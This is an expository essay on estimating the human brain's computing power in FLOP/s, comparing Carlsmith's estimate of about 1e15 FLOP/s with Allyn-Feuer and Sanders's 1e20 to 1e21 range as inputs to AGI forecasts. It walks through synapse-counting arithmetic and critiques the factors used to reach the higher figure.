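# Estimating the human brain's useful computation, and the 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s range in AGI forecasts

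## What a FLOP/s figure for the brain can mean

The human brain is the only system known to perform the whole range of human tasks. Forecasters have therefore long used estimates of its computing power to make a first guess at how large a computer an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. An AGI is a system that can do nearly all the work that people do. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast when computer hardware would match the brain's computing power. More recent forecasters use the same kind of estimate in calculating what it would cost to train and run an AGI.

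Most forecasters put the brain near 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 1e20 to 1e21, which is one of their main reasons for thinking that AGI as cheap as human labour is so unlikely by 2043. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, or five orders of magnitude.

Part of that gap comes from a dispute about neurons. Another part has little to do with biology and arises because "How much does the brain compute?" can mean several different things, with very different answers. A FLOP/s figure is of little use to readers who don't know which meaning the author intended.

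### Units and counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, gives the speeds of two machines for comparison. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at the time, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs 4e17. Matching the brain would therefore take ten V100s if its figure is 1e15 FLOP/s, or 2,500 Fugakus if it is 1e21.

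The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron collects signals on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells. When a spike arrives at a synapse (a synaptic event), it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, which is a large part of how the brain learns.

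The human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, and runs on 10 to 20 watts, compared with 300 watts for a single V100 GPU. Even basic counts like these can be unreliable. Neuroscientists long believed that glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumbered neurons ten to one, until better methods gave a ratio of about one to one.

The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so it has no FLOP/s rating like that of a V100 GPU, which was engineered to perform FLOP. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s and the right program could do what the brain does. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks a town's steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Bricks can make good bridges, but the question has no answer until someone specifies what the bricks are supposed to achieve.

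### Four questions

Four questions tend to hide behind a FLOP/s figure for the brain:

- How many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does?
- How many would it take to simulate the brain's biology?
- How much computing do the laws of physics permit on the brain's energy supply?
- What is the least that any program would need in order to do the same tasks?

A pocket calculator shows how widely FLOP/s figures for one device can differ. Suppose, in round numbers, that it has 5,000 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), a clock that ticks 100,000 times a second and a power draw of a thousandth of a watt. Its owner is adding up the price of a hundred identical chairs, at one addition per second. A computer that does 1 FLOP/s is enough to replace the calculator. An engineer who didn't know what the calculator was for might simulate every transistor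 at every tick, which at one FLOP each would take 5e8 FLOP/s. A physicist could instead calculate a limit from the power draw alone. Erasing a bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit, so a thousandth of a watt at room temperature allows at most about 3e17 erasures per second. The owner could also have multiplied the price of one chair by a hundred, and one operation over the same hundred seconds is 0.01 FLOP/s. All four numbers are correct, but the transistor-based figure is 500 million times the computing power needed to replace the calculator.

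Real chips show similar gaps. A V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s the chip delivers. Carlsmith also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, by Michael Steil and collaborators. Their computer took about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502.

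The V100 overestimate is about as large as the gap between 1e15 and 1e20. The match is a coincidence, and it does not prove that the higher brain figure includes the wrong parts. Neurons are not transistors, and a neuron contains plenty of machinery that might matter. But the V100 example shows that choosing the wrong level of detail could alone produce a disagreement this large. An estimate can also be too low if the model leaves out something the brain's abilities depend on.

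Forecasters care most about how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, since an AGI has to do the brain's work but need not copy its cells. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as writing code that solves a complex software problem within an hour of reading it, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The deadlines turn a total amount of arithmetic into a rate. Learning something new is also a task, so the estimate has to cover the changes that learning makes in the brain. It excludes consciousness and whatever the body contributes. "Useful computation" here means the FLOP/s that a well-programmed computer would need to reproduce what the brain's processing contributes to performing tasks. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, mostly on the basis of counting signals through synapses.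 He adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

The compute needed to simulate the brain's biology depends on how much of it the simulation includes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates, lists figures by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 1e25 FLOP/s for a model that includes the cells' metabolism. A faithful enough simulation would do the brain's tasks, so the compute it needs is an upper bound on the brain's useful computation. But it would also use compute to reproduce everything a cell does to stay alive.

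At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7e21 bit erasures per second. The same limit applies to a heating pad that gives off 20 watts at that temperature, so we can learn little about thinking from it. The limit is still informative when compared with the computation that simulations require. The metabolic model would do more than a thousand FLOP for every bit the brain could erase, and it seems unlikely that much of that arithmetic is useful computation in the sense above.

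Nobody knows the minimum compute a program would need to do what the brain does. For some tasks it is clearly far below what the brain uses. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers (up to ten digits each) in their head uses a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith grants that this test is unfair because evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and that recognising predators and food would be a better one. Paul Christiano, one of the experts he consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also take up most of its resources. If so, the minimum for the full range of human tasks cannot be very far below what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. Even so, the program that needs the least compute may be one that no engineer or training process would ever find,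 so the first AGI could need much more than the minimum.

It is not obvious which of these questions the figure of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it as the computation the brain performs and use it as a starting point for estimating AGI's needs, without claiming that AGI must match it. They think AGI might need much less, because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or much more, because early versions of anything tend to be poor. They give an 80% chance that the requirement falls within four orders of magnitude of the brain figure, in either direction. But the brain does not run floating-point operations, so "the computation the brain performs" has no literal value in FLOP/s. Their case for the number relies on how large an artificial network must be to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron, which is evidence about how much computation would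 be enough to do what the brain does.

### Enough and required

Showing that a FLOP/s budget is enough takes one program that does the job within it, or at least a convincing design for one. Showing that the budget is required means ruling out every program that uses less compute, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, says this asymmetry is present throughout his work. Similarly, counting 100,000 bricks in an existing bridge shows that 100,000 are enough, but not whether 60,000 would have been.

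Evidence that a large amount of computation would suffice is not evidence that a smaller amount would fall short. If a very detailed model of a neuron reproduces its behaviour, the computation the model uses is an upper bound on what is needed, and a model that uses less may do equally well. To argue that the brain needs 1e20 FLOP/s, one must show that less demanding models fail in ways that matter to the tasks.

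The distinction also affects how to read Carlsmith's conclusions. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. An estimate near 1e21 is therefore compatible with his view but gets little support from it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead treat the two numbers as the ends of a range for the computation occurring in the brain, and find it somewhat reassuring that their estimate falls near the top of that range.

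The claim that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough is also a judgement, and nobody has demonstrated it by building a system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. More data alone might not solve this. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 processor as it ran classic video games. They could observe and alter anything in the simulation. The chip has only 3,510 transistors, according to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), which discusses the experiment as a lesson for tinnitus research. The analyses revealed interesting structure in the data but did not explain how the processor works.

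The evidence is too thin to prove either that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough or that 1e20 is required, so an estimate depends a lot on where one starts. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed start with simple models that have had some success and want a strong reason to add detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want a strong reason to leave anything out.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

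Besides doing arithmetic, a computer must store data and move it to the arithmetic units, which sit idle if storage or data movement is too slow. Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step because he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming adequate memory, bandwidth and other resources. So a machine rated at 1e15 FLOP/s might fail to run a brain-level program even if 1e15 is the right figure and the program exists.

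A chip's FLOP/s rating also depends on the conditions assumed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that NVIDIA's H100 chip reaches about 4e15 FLOP/s in the best case, with low-precision numbers and every unit busy, and they assume about 1e15 in real use. That factor of four is very small compared with the gap between the brain estimates, but it matters when converting FLOP/s into dollars.

AI Impacts has tried to measure the brain by its communication instead, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow the links in a large network. It estimates the brain's performance at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. In the eight supercomputers it examined, TEPS and FLOP/s were roughly proportional. If the same ratio held for the brain, this range would correspond to about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether it does.

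## Counting signals through synapses

Most estimates near 1e15 FLOP/s come from multiplying three numbers: the number of synapses in the brain, the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and the FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one spike. The first two give the number of synaptic events per second, which biologists can estimate from measurements. The third depends on a judgement about how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the brain's tasks.

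Carlsmith uses ranges of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per event. The low values give 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s, and the high values give 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s. Two of the four orders of magnitude between these totals come from the FLOP per event, and the synapse count and firing rate contribute one each.

He counts signals between cells because a process inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduces the signals can leave out most of the neuron's chemistry. People who favour higher estimates doubt that a few FLOP per event can reproduce those signals.

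Ralph Merkle used this method in 1989, multiplying 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 operations per second. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2e16. Carlsmith lists about ten estimates of this type, ranging from 1e12 to 1e17, and warns that a flaw in the method would undermine all of them. They differ mainly in their assumed synapse counts and firing rates, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the method is sound.

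### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show averages between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that ordinary recordings could miss them.

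Energy use is a second line of evidence. Each spike lets ions flow across the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003, Peter Lennie estimated from the energy use of the human cortex that its neurons average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose parameters that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, the estimate rose only to 0.94. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith gives most weight to the limits on energy use and so uses 0.1 to 1.

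Human recordings suggest somewhat higher firing rates. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts typical baseline rates in the human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, with some cortical neurons averaging 10 to 20 or more during tasks. Many of these recordings come from patients, and they may share the bias towards active cells. The same report gives 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of the human brain. Multiplying this count by the baseline rates gives roughly 8e13 to 7e14 synaptic events per second in the neocortex, while Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second would give about 3e13. All these totals fall within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 events per second.

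Estimates that use maximum firing rates are far higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, about one per synapse, and then by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron can fire given the brief pause it needs after each spike. The result is 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s, but this assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate all the time, which on Lennie's figures would take more energy than the body could supply. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same calculation would give 9e12 to 9e14 FLOP/s.

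| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1 | 1e13 |
| Carlsmith, high | 1e15 | 1 | 100 | 1e17 |
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, low | 8.6e13 | 1,000 | 1 | 8.6e16 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, high | 8.6e14 | 2,000 | 1 | 1.72e18 |

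The firing rate cannot explain the gap between 1e15 and 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that neurons average as many as 10 spikes per second, and even that rate would raise his top figure only to 1e18 FLOP/s. At 1e15 synaptic events per second, reaching 1e20 FLOP/s would take 100,000 FLOP per event, a thousand times his upper estimate of 100.

### What 1 to 100 FLOP per event covers

The case for a single FLOP is that a program can store a synapse's strength as a number and add it to a running total of the receiving neuron's voltage each time a spike arrives. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 levels. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

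Real synapses are more complicated than this. The probability that a spike releases chemicals varies from below 10% at some synapses to above 90% at others. A spike's effect also rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close, so the combined effect of two spikes can depend on the time between them. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this rise and fall. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise it with little computation or leave it out.

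Simulating the randomness probably takes little computation too. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano expected that a chip could simulate the random release from a synapse with ten packets of transmitter using about the energy of one FLOP. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for such complications.

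Learning needs its own allowance. Carlsmith again budgets 1 to 100 FLOP per event, but the evidence here is weaker because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. He compares several candidates:

- In Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two cells it joins. An update costs perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP.
- Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, works out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
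- A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times the cost of a simple synapse.

Energy use offers a rough check on how much computation learning adds. Lennie's figures imply that ordinary signalling takes more than half of the neocortex's energy. If computation scales with energy use, including learning should less than double the estimate for signalling alone. That assumption is doubtful, because a process that uses almost none of the brain's energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate. Konrad Kording suggested that learning could require much more computation if the brain adjusts its ion channels as well as its synapses, since it has far more channels than synapses. Carlsmith says he can't rule out such possibilities, but he doesn't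 think ignorance about learning is itself a reason to expect a high number.

The total must also cover the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. For this he adds another 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, based on neuron models of varying detail. He includes nothing for the brain's other ways of signalling, although some of them clearly matter. For example, neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift between cells, affect whole groups of neurons, but it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Some glia also process information, but one estimate puts the energy use of each non-neuronal cell at only about 3% of a neuron's.

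Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, a less visible assumption that matters more than any of these. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With updates every millisecond, one FLOP per update comes to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and 100 FLOP per update would come to 1e19 to 1e20. A forecaster could therefore get close to 1e20 by counting updates to idle synapses, without any unusual view of biology. Some of those updates might be necessary if an idle synapse is still doing something that affects later signals, but a well-written program can skip a synapse whose state isn't changing.

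### The probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance with the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s. His median estimate for the kind of brain model he considers best supported is also around 1e15 FLOP/s.

These probabilities are his overall judgement after weighing the experts' views and several other methods, and no formula produces them. Two simple calculations do give 1e15. It is the midpoint between 1e13 and 1e17 on a logarithmic scale, and it is also 1e14 events per second multiplied by 10 FLOP each. A person could accept both probabilities and still think it almost 50% likely that the requirement lies between 1e15 and 1e21.

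Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that his interviewees were not a representative sample, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Several were open to much higher figures, mainly because of what might happen inside a neuron's branches. Still, he finds the arguments that his range is too high more persuasive than those that it is too low.

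### Arguments for a lower figure

He would most like to see the argument from redundancy investigated further. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many to represent the same thing. Recordings show that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways. Digital hardware has no comparable noise problem, so a program might track those ten quantities directly without simulating most of the neurons. Nobody knows how much this would reduce the compute estimate for the whole brain. A summary that captures a network's activity during one simple task might also fail on another.

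Leaving whole regions out of the estimate looks less promising. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and disputed reports describe people born without one whose intelligence was barely affected. But Carlsmith doesn't cut his estimate by 80%. Most cerebellar neurons appear to have few synapses, so the region accounts for a smaller share of the events he counts than of the neurons. Some human tasks, such as surgery or calligraphy, also probably depend on it.

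Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes lower and calls 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what an AGI would need. He thinks Carlsmith's count of synaptic events is too generous and narrows it to between 1e13 and 1e14 per second. He also expects that programmers won't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. For example, if the cortex represents each object by activating a scattered set of neurons from a huge pool, a computer could use a serial number instead. A column of about 100 closely connected neurons might also carry out a function that a programmer could write in a few lines. Byrnes admits that nobody really knows what these columns do, so his figure depends on simplifications that researchers have yet to find.

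If he is right, a single gaming graphics card can do nearly all the required arithmetic. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 is rated at about 8e13 FLOP/s. One objection is that graphics chips reach such speeds only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, in which nearly every entry counts, whereas a neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours and is silent most of the time. Suppose a dense grid needs ten entries for every real synapse. A brain with 1e14 synapses would need 1e15 entries, most of them zeros, and updating them all 100 times a second would take 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the 1e14 figure.

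Memory bandwidth is a further obstacle. If each operation has to fetch one byte, 1e14 operations per second require 1e14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move only about 1e12 bytes per second, so supplying the data would take about a hundred cards, even though one card could almost do the arithmetic.

This objection is strong against plans to run a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain on graphics chips. Byrnes does not plan to do this, and his program would not store a number for every synapse. Carlsmith treats the wasted multiplications as an engineering problem and notes that some newer chips are designed to skip zeros. So the inefficiency matters more for how many chips of a given design an AGI might need than for how much useful computation the brain does. These become the same question only if nobody finds a program that suits the hardware better than a direct copy does.

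### Checking the total against communication

Signals between neurons are easier to count than what happens inside them, so an estimate based on communication could help check the synapse calculation. AI Impacts' estimate, which uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), is 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, higher than Carlsmith's best guess.

The AI Impacts estimate based on traversed edges per second (TEPS) is less independent of the standard method than it looks, because both count the same synaptic events and differ only in how many FLOP they assign to each. AI Impacts puts the brain at 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and uses firing rates of 0.1 to 2 per second. Multiplying these gives 1.8e13 to 6.4e14, which is exactly its TEPS range. The median of the eight supercomputers in its sample followed 1.9 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per link. That ratio reflects how engineers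 balanced arithmetic against data movement, and applying it to the brain assumes that evolution produced the same balance.

Open Philanthropy recorded a different comparison by Christiano, based on how fast the brain and a V100 graphics processor move data. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to within a millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits, because it could have arrived in any of a thousand one-millisecond slots. From the total length of the brain's wiring, Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones. A V100 moves about 1e12 bytes per second to and from its own memory, 10 times the brain's short-distance rate, and 3e11 to other chips, 300 times the long-distance rate. Christiano reasoned that if we knew nothing else about the brain, we should guess that its computing power is also at or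 below the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

His result is at least a hundred times lower than AI Impacts' estimate, although both start from spikes. One reason is that AI Impacts counts a spike again at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches, while 1e11 bytes per second is roughly what the brain's neurons would send if each spike counted once. The result also depends on the reference machine. Christiano pointed out that older processors did less computing for each byte they moved, so using them as the reference would lower the estimate further. Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate and gave this method little weight. Neither estimate comes near 1e20, but they differ too much to offer much support for 1e15.

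### Figures in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use numbers in this region, mostly without new evidence for them. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, and describes the published range as 1e15 to 1e17. It uses the brain as a convenient unit of a civilisation's computing capacity, and does not claim that a 1e16 FLOP/s computer would reproduce a human mind. According to the paper, counting spikes through synapses gives the low end of the range, and including dendritic processing and the slower chemical and glial signals raises the figure by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith looked at those slower signals and expected them to add little. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* also says each synapse has 4.7 distinguishable states, when the study it cites found 4.7 bits, but this error doesn't affect its FLOP/s figure.

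The neuromorphic paper's total is higher because it uses maximum firing rates, so that total isn't evidence that the brain computes more than Carlsmith thought. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is more useful because its firing rates come from human recordings. Those rates favour the upper part of Carlsmith's range for synaptic events, but they don't determine how many FLOP each event is worth.

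## How the range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s was derived

The range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's entry to the AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. Entrants could estimate the probability of AGI existing by 2043, where "AGI" meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten events that they think must all happen first. They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to an AGI costing less than $25 to run per hour of human-equivalent work. To estimate that cost, they needed to know how much computing an AGI would do, and they began with the brain.

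### The calculation

They corrected earlier estimates upwards. They started with figures from a 2020 draft report on the compute needed to train an AGI, written by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy. By their account, Cotra assumed 1e15 synapses, about one spike per second at each, and one FLOP per spike, which comes to 1e15 FLOP/s. In several calculations she added what they call a "fudge factor" of ten, which gives 1e16. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's research, so her estimate and his are not independent.

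Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply Cotra's figures by about 1,000 because they think a real neuron does far more than an artificial one. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a stored number, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. They think the hundreds of proteins in a real synapse would be unnecessary if the synapse only stored one number. The size of the factor appears to come from a study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who used an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single neuron.

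They multiply by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second but on average fires about once, so they count 100 "decisions" about whether to fire for every spike. They compare counting only the spikes to estimating the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

| Step | Factor | Low total (FLOP/s) | High total (FLOP/s) |
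|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate, without and with her extra factor of ten | – | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| Complexity of real neurons | 1,000 | 1e18 | 1e19 |
| Computing between spikes | 100 | 1e20 | 1e21 |

The low estimate of 1e20 FLOP/s equals 1e9 FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 1e11 neurons. At that rate, a V100 graphics processor could do the work of only about 100,000 neurons.

The final range spans a factor of ten only because Cotra's figures do, so it doesn't measure how far off the estimate might be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a single value for each of their two corrections, although both are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. If the correction for complexity could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, for example, the range would run from 1e18 to 1e22 FLOP/s.

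The average firing rate does not affect the estimate. If neurons fired once every ten seconds instead of once a second, Cotra's method would give a tenth as much, but there would be 1,000 decisions per spike instead of 100, so the total would be the same. Evidence from energy use that neurons fire rarely is therefore no argument against this estimate. The estimate does depend on the number of synapses and the number of decisions per second. With 1e14 synapses, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it falls to between 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP/s. The figure of 100 decisions per second is not extreme, since many brain simulations update every millisecond. Using that rate would raise the estimate to between 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP/s.

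### Two weak steps

The factor of 1,000 is a ratio of artificial neurons to real ones, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use it as a ratio of FLOP. The FLOP an artificial network uses depend mainly on its number of connections, so a neuron that takes 1,000 units to imitate could take more or less than 1,000 times the FLOP that Cotra allowed. They also apply the factor to an estimate that assumes one FLOP per synaptic event. Carlsmith allows up to 100, partly to cover complications that a single FLOP leaves out, so multiplying his higher figures by 1,000 would count some of that complexity twice.

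The factor of 100 has a different problem, which is that Cotra and Carlsmith count spikes when they arrive at a synapse, so their totals already include the work of a neuron that receives many spikes without firing. With 1e15 synapses and 1e11 neurons, the average neuron has 10,000 synapses. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the neuron does 10,000 additions per second, whether or not it fires. Comparing its running total with its threshold 100 times a second would add 100 operations per second, or 1%.

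The factor of 100 applies only if a program has to process all 10,000 synapses again for every decision, including the 9,900 or so that have received nothing in the last hundredth of a second. Carlsmith's method skips those synapses. This could be a mistake, because if signals interact in complicated ways along a neuron's branches, a program might have to recalculate the state of the whole cell at every step. But the factor of 1,000 depends on much the same claim about neurons. Anyone who rejects that claim has little reason to accept the factor of 100 either, and would end up close to Cotra's original figures.

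### What the range is supposed to measure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the range as a biological anchor, which is a quantity taken from biology as a starting point for estimating the compute AGI needs. They think nothing else gives a better first guess, though they don't think AGI has to emulate neurons and suggest it may be as different from a brain as an aeroplane is from a bird.

They built the range up from synapses and did not use the brain's energy supply, so it is not a physical ceiling either. It is close to the physical ceiling, though, which is about 7e21 bit erasures per second. In an online forum discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano inferred that they thought the brain runs near that limit, but Sanders denied this.

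Christiano called the range "useful computation" in the same discussion. He wrote that the paper seemed to be claiming that the brain does 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s of useful computation, and that he didn't know how it was comparing brains with floating-point operations. Sanders didn't dispute the wording, but it is a stronger claim than saying that the brain does this much computation, because a cell can do many complicated things that don't affect how well a person drives or writes.

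Christiano thought the estimate depended on the view that a computer would have to simulate neurons precisely to be as useful as a brain. He found this implausible, and thought odds of around 50-50 would be more reasonable than their confidence, even before considering the success of machine learning. Sanders replied that they did not hold this view. Christiano then pointed out that they had used the computation needed to run a fairly precise model of a neuron as their estimate of its complexity, and asked them to fill in the missing steps.

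The computation needed to imitate a neuron can be used to measure what the neuron contributes, even if an AGI doesn't have to imitate neurons. But this requires a reason to think that the imitated details are useful. The best candidate in the essay is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that evolution has aggressively optimised brains to use their computing capacity efficiently. If so, neurons probably don't contain much that is useless for computation. But neurons also have to develop from a single fertilised egg, stay alive and be repaired, and much of their complexity could be there for those purposes.

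### Their reading of Carlsmith

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders understate their disagreement with Carlsmith. They write that his four methods converge on a range of about 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s, and that only the lower part of that range is wrong.

The four methods do not converge on that range. The one he trusts most, based on the brain's signalling, gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He gives less weight to scaling up from parts of the brain whose functions artificial systems can already approximate, and treats the visual cortex results as weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low. The method based on the brain's energy supply gives only an upper bound, and he gives little weight to the one based on communication.

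Carlsmith judged separately that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough and that a requirement above 1e21 is unlikely, so the two figures are not the ends of a single estimated range. His probabilities allow for a requirement of 1e20 to 1e21, but his preferred range ends a thousand times below 1e20.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this doubtful upper end their central value. They put a 40% chance on AGI needing 1e22 FLOP/s or more, while Carlsmith thinks a requirement that high is unlikely. The two probabilities aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough with the right software, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are forecasting AGIs that might be badly designed. Even so, a reader who accepted Carlsmith's conclusions would not centre a forecast on 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s.

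The overlap at the top of Carlsmith's range is also weak support for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, because both use the same study, by Beniaguev and colleagues. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that study led Carlsmith to one estimate at the top of his range, several orders of magnitude above his others of the same type. They believe this estimate is close to the truth and the others are too low. They may be right, but the estimate is not independent confirmation of their own.

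Some of the disagreement comes from what each side already found believable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call it "an astonishing claim" that the brain might do no more computing than one H100 chip. People who start from the success of artificial networks find this less astonishing.

### How far Sanders would lower it

In the forum discussion, Christiano summarised the estimate as about 1e7 FLOP/s for each synapse. Sanders called this a "pretty fair summary" but corrected the figure to 1e6. (Dividing the range by 1e15 synapses gives 1e5 to 1e6.) He then said that he could easily be persuaded to go a bit lower, and gave three reasons:

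- A neuron that can fire 100 times a second doesn't transmit 100 times as much information as one spike per second suggests. He thought this might be worth one order of magnitude.
- A smaller artificial network might be able to reproduce a neuron's behaviour, even though nobody had found one.
- It may take many artificial neurons to simulate one synapse, but it probably also takes many synapses to simulate one artificial neuron.

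A short calculation shows why he might have settled on one order of magnitude for the information a neuron transmits. If a second is divided into 100 slots, and a neuron is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each, its activity over that second carries 100 bits. But if it fires in only one slot in a hundred on average, nearly every slot is predictably silent and the total falls to about 8 bits. The file of 1s and 0s from their analogy would then compress to about a twelfth of its size, so the analogy supports a factor closer to 10 than to 100. This doesn't prove that the neuron does a twelfth of the computing, since determining when to stay silent might take a lot of computation.

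The possibility of a smaller network remains open because Beniaguev and colleagues showed only that a network of a certain size is enough.

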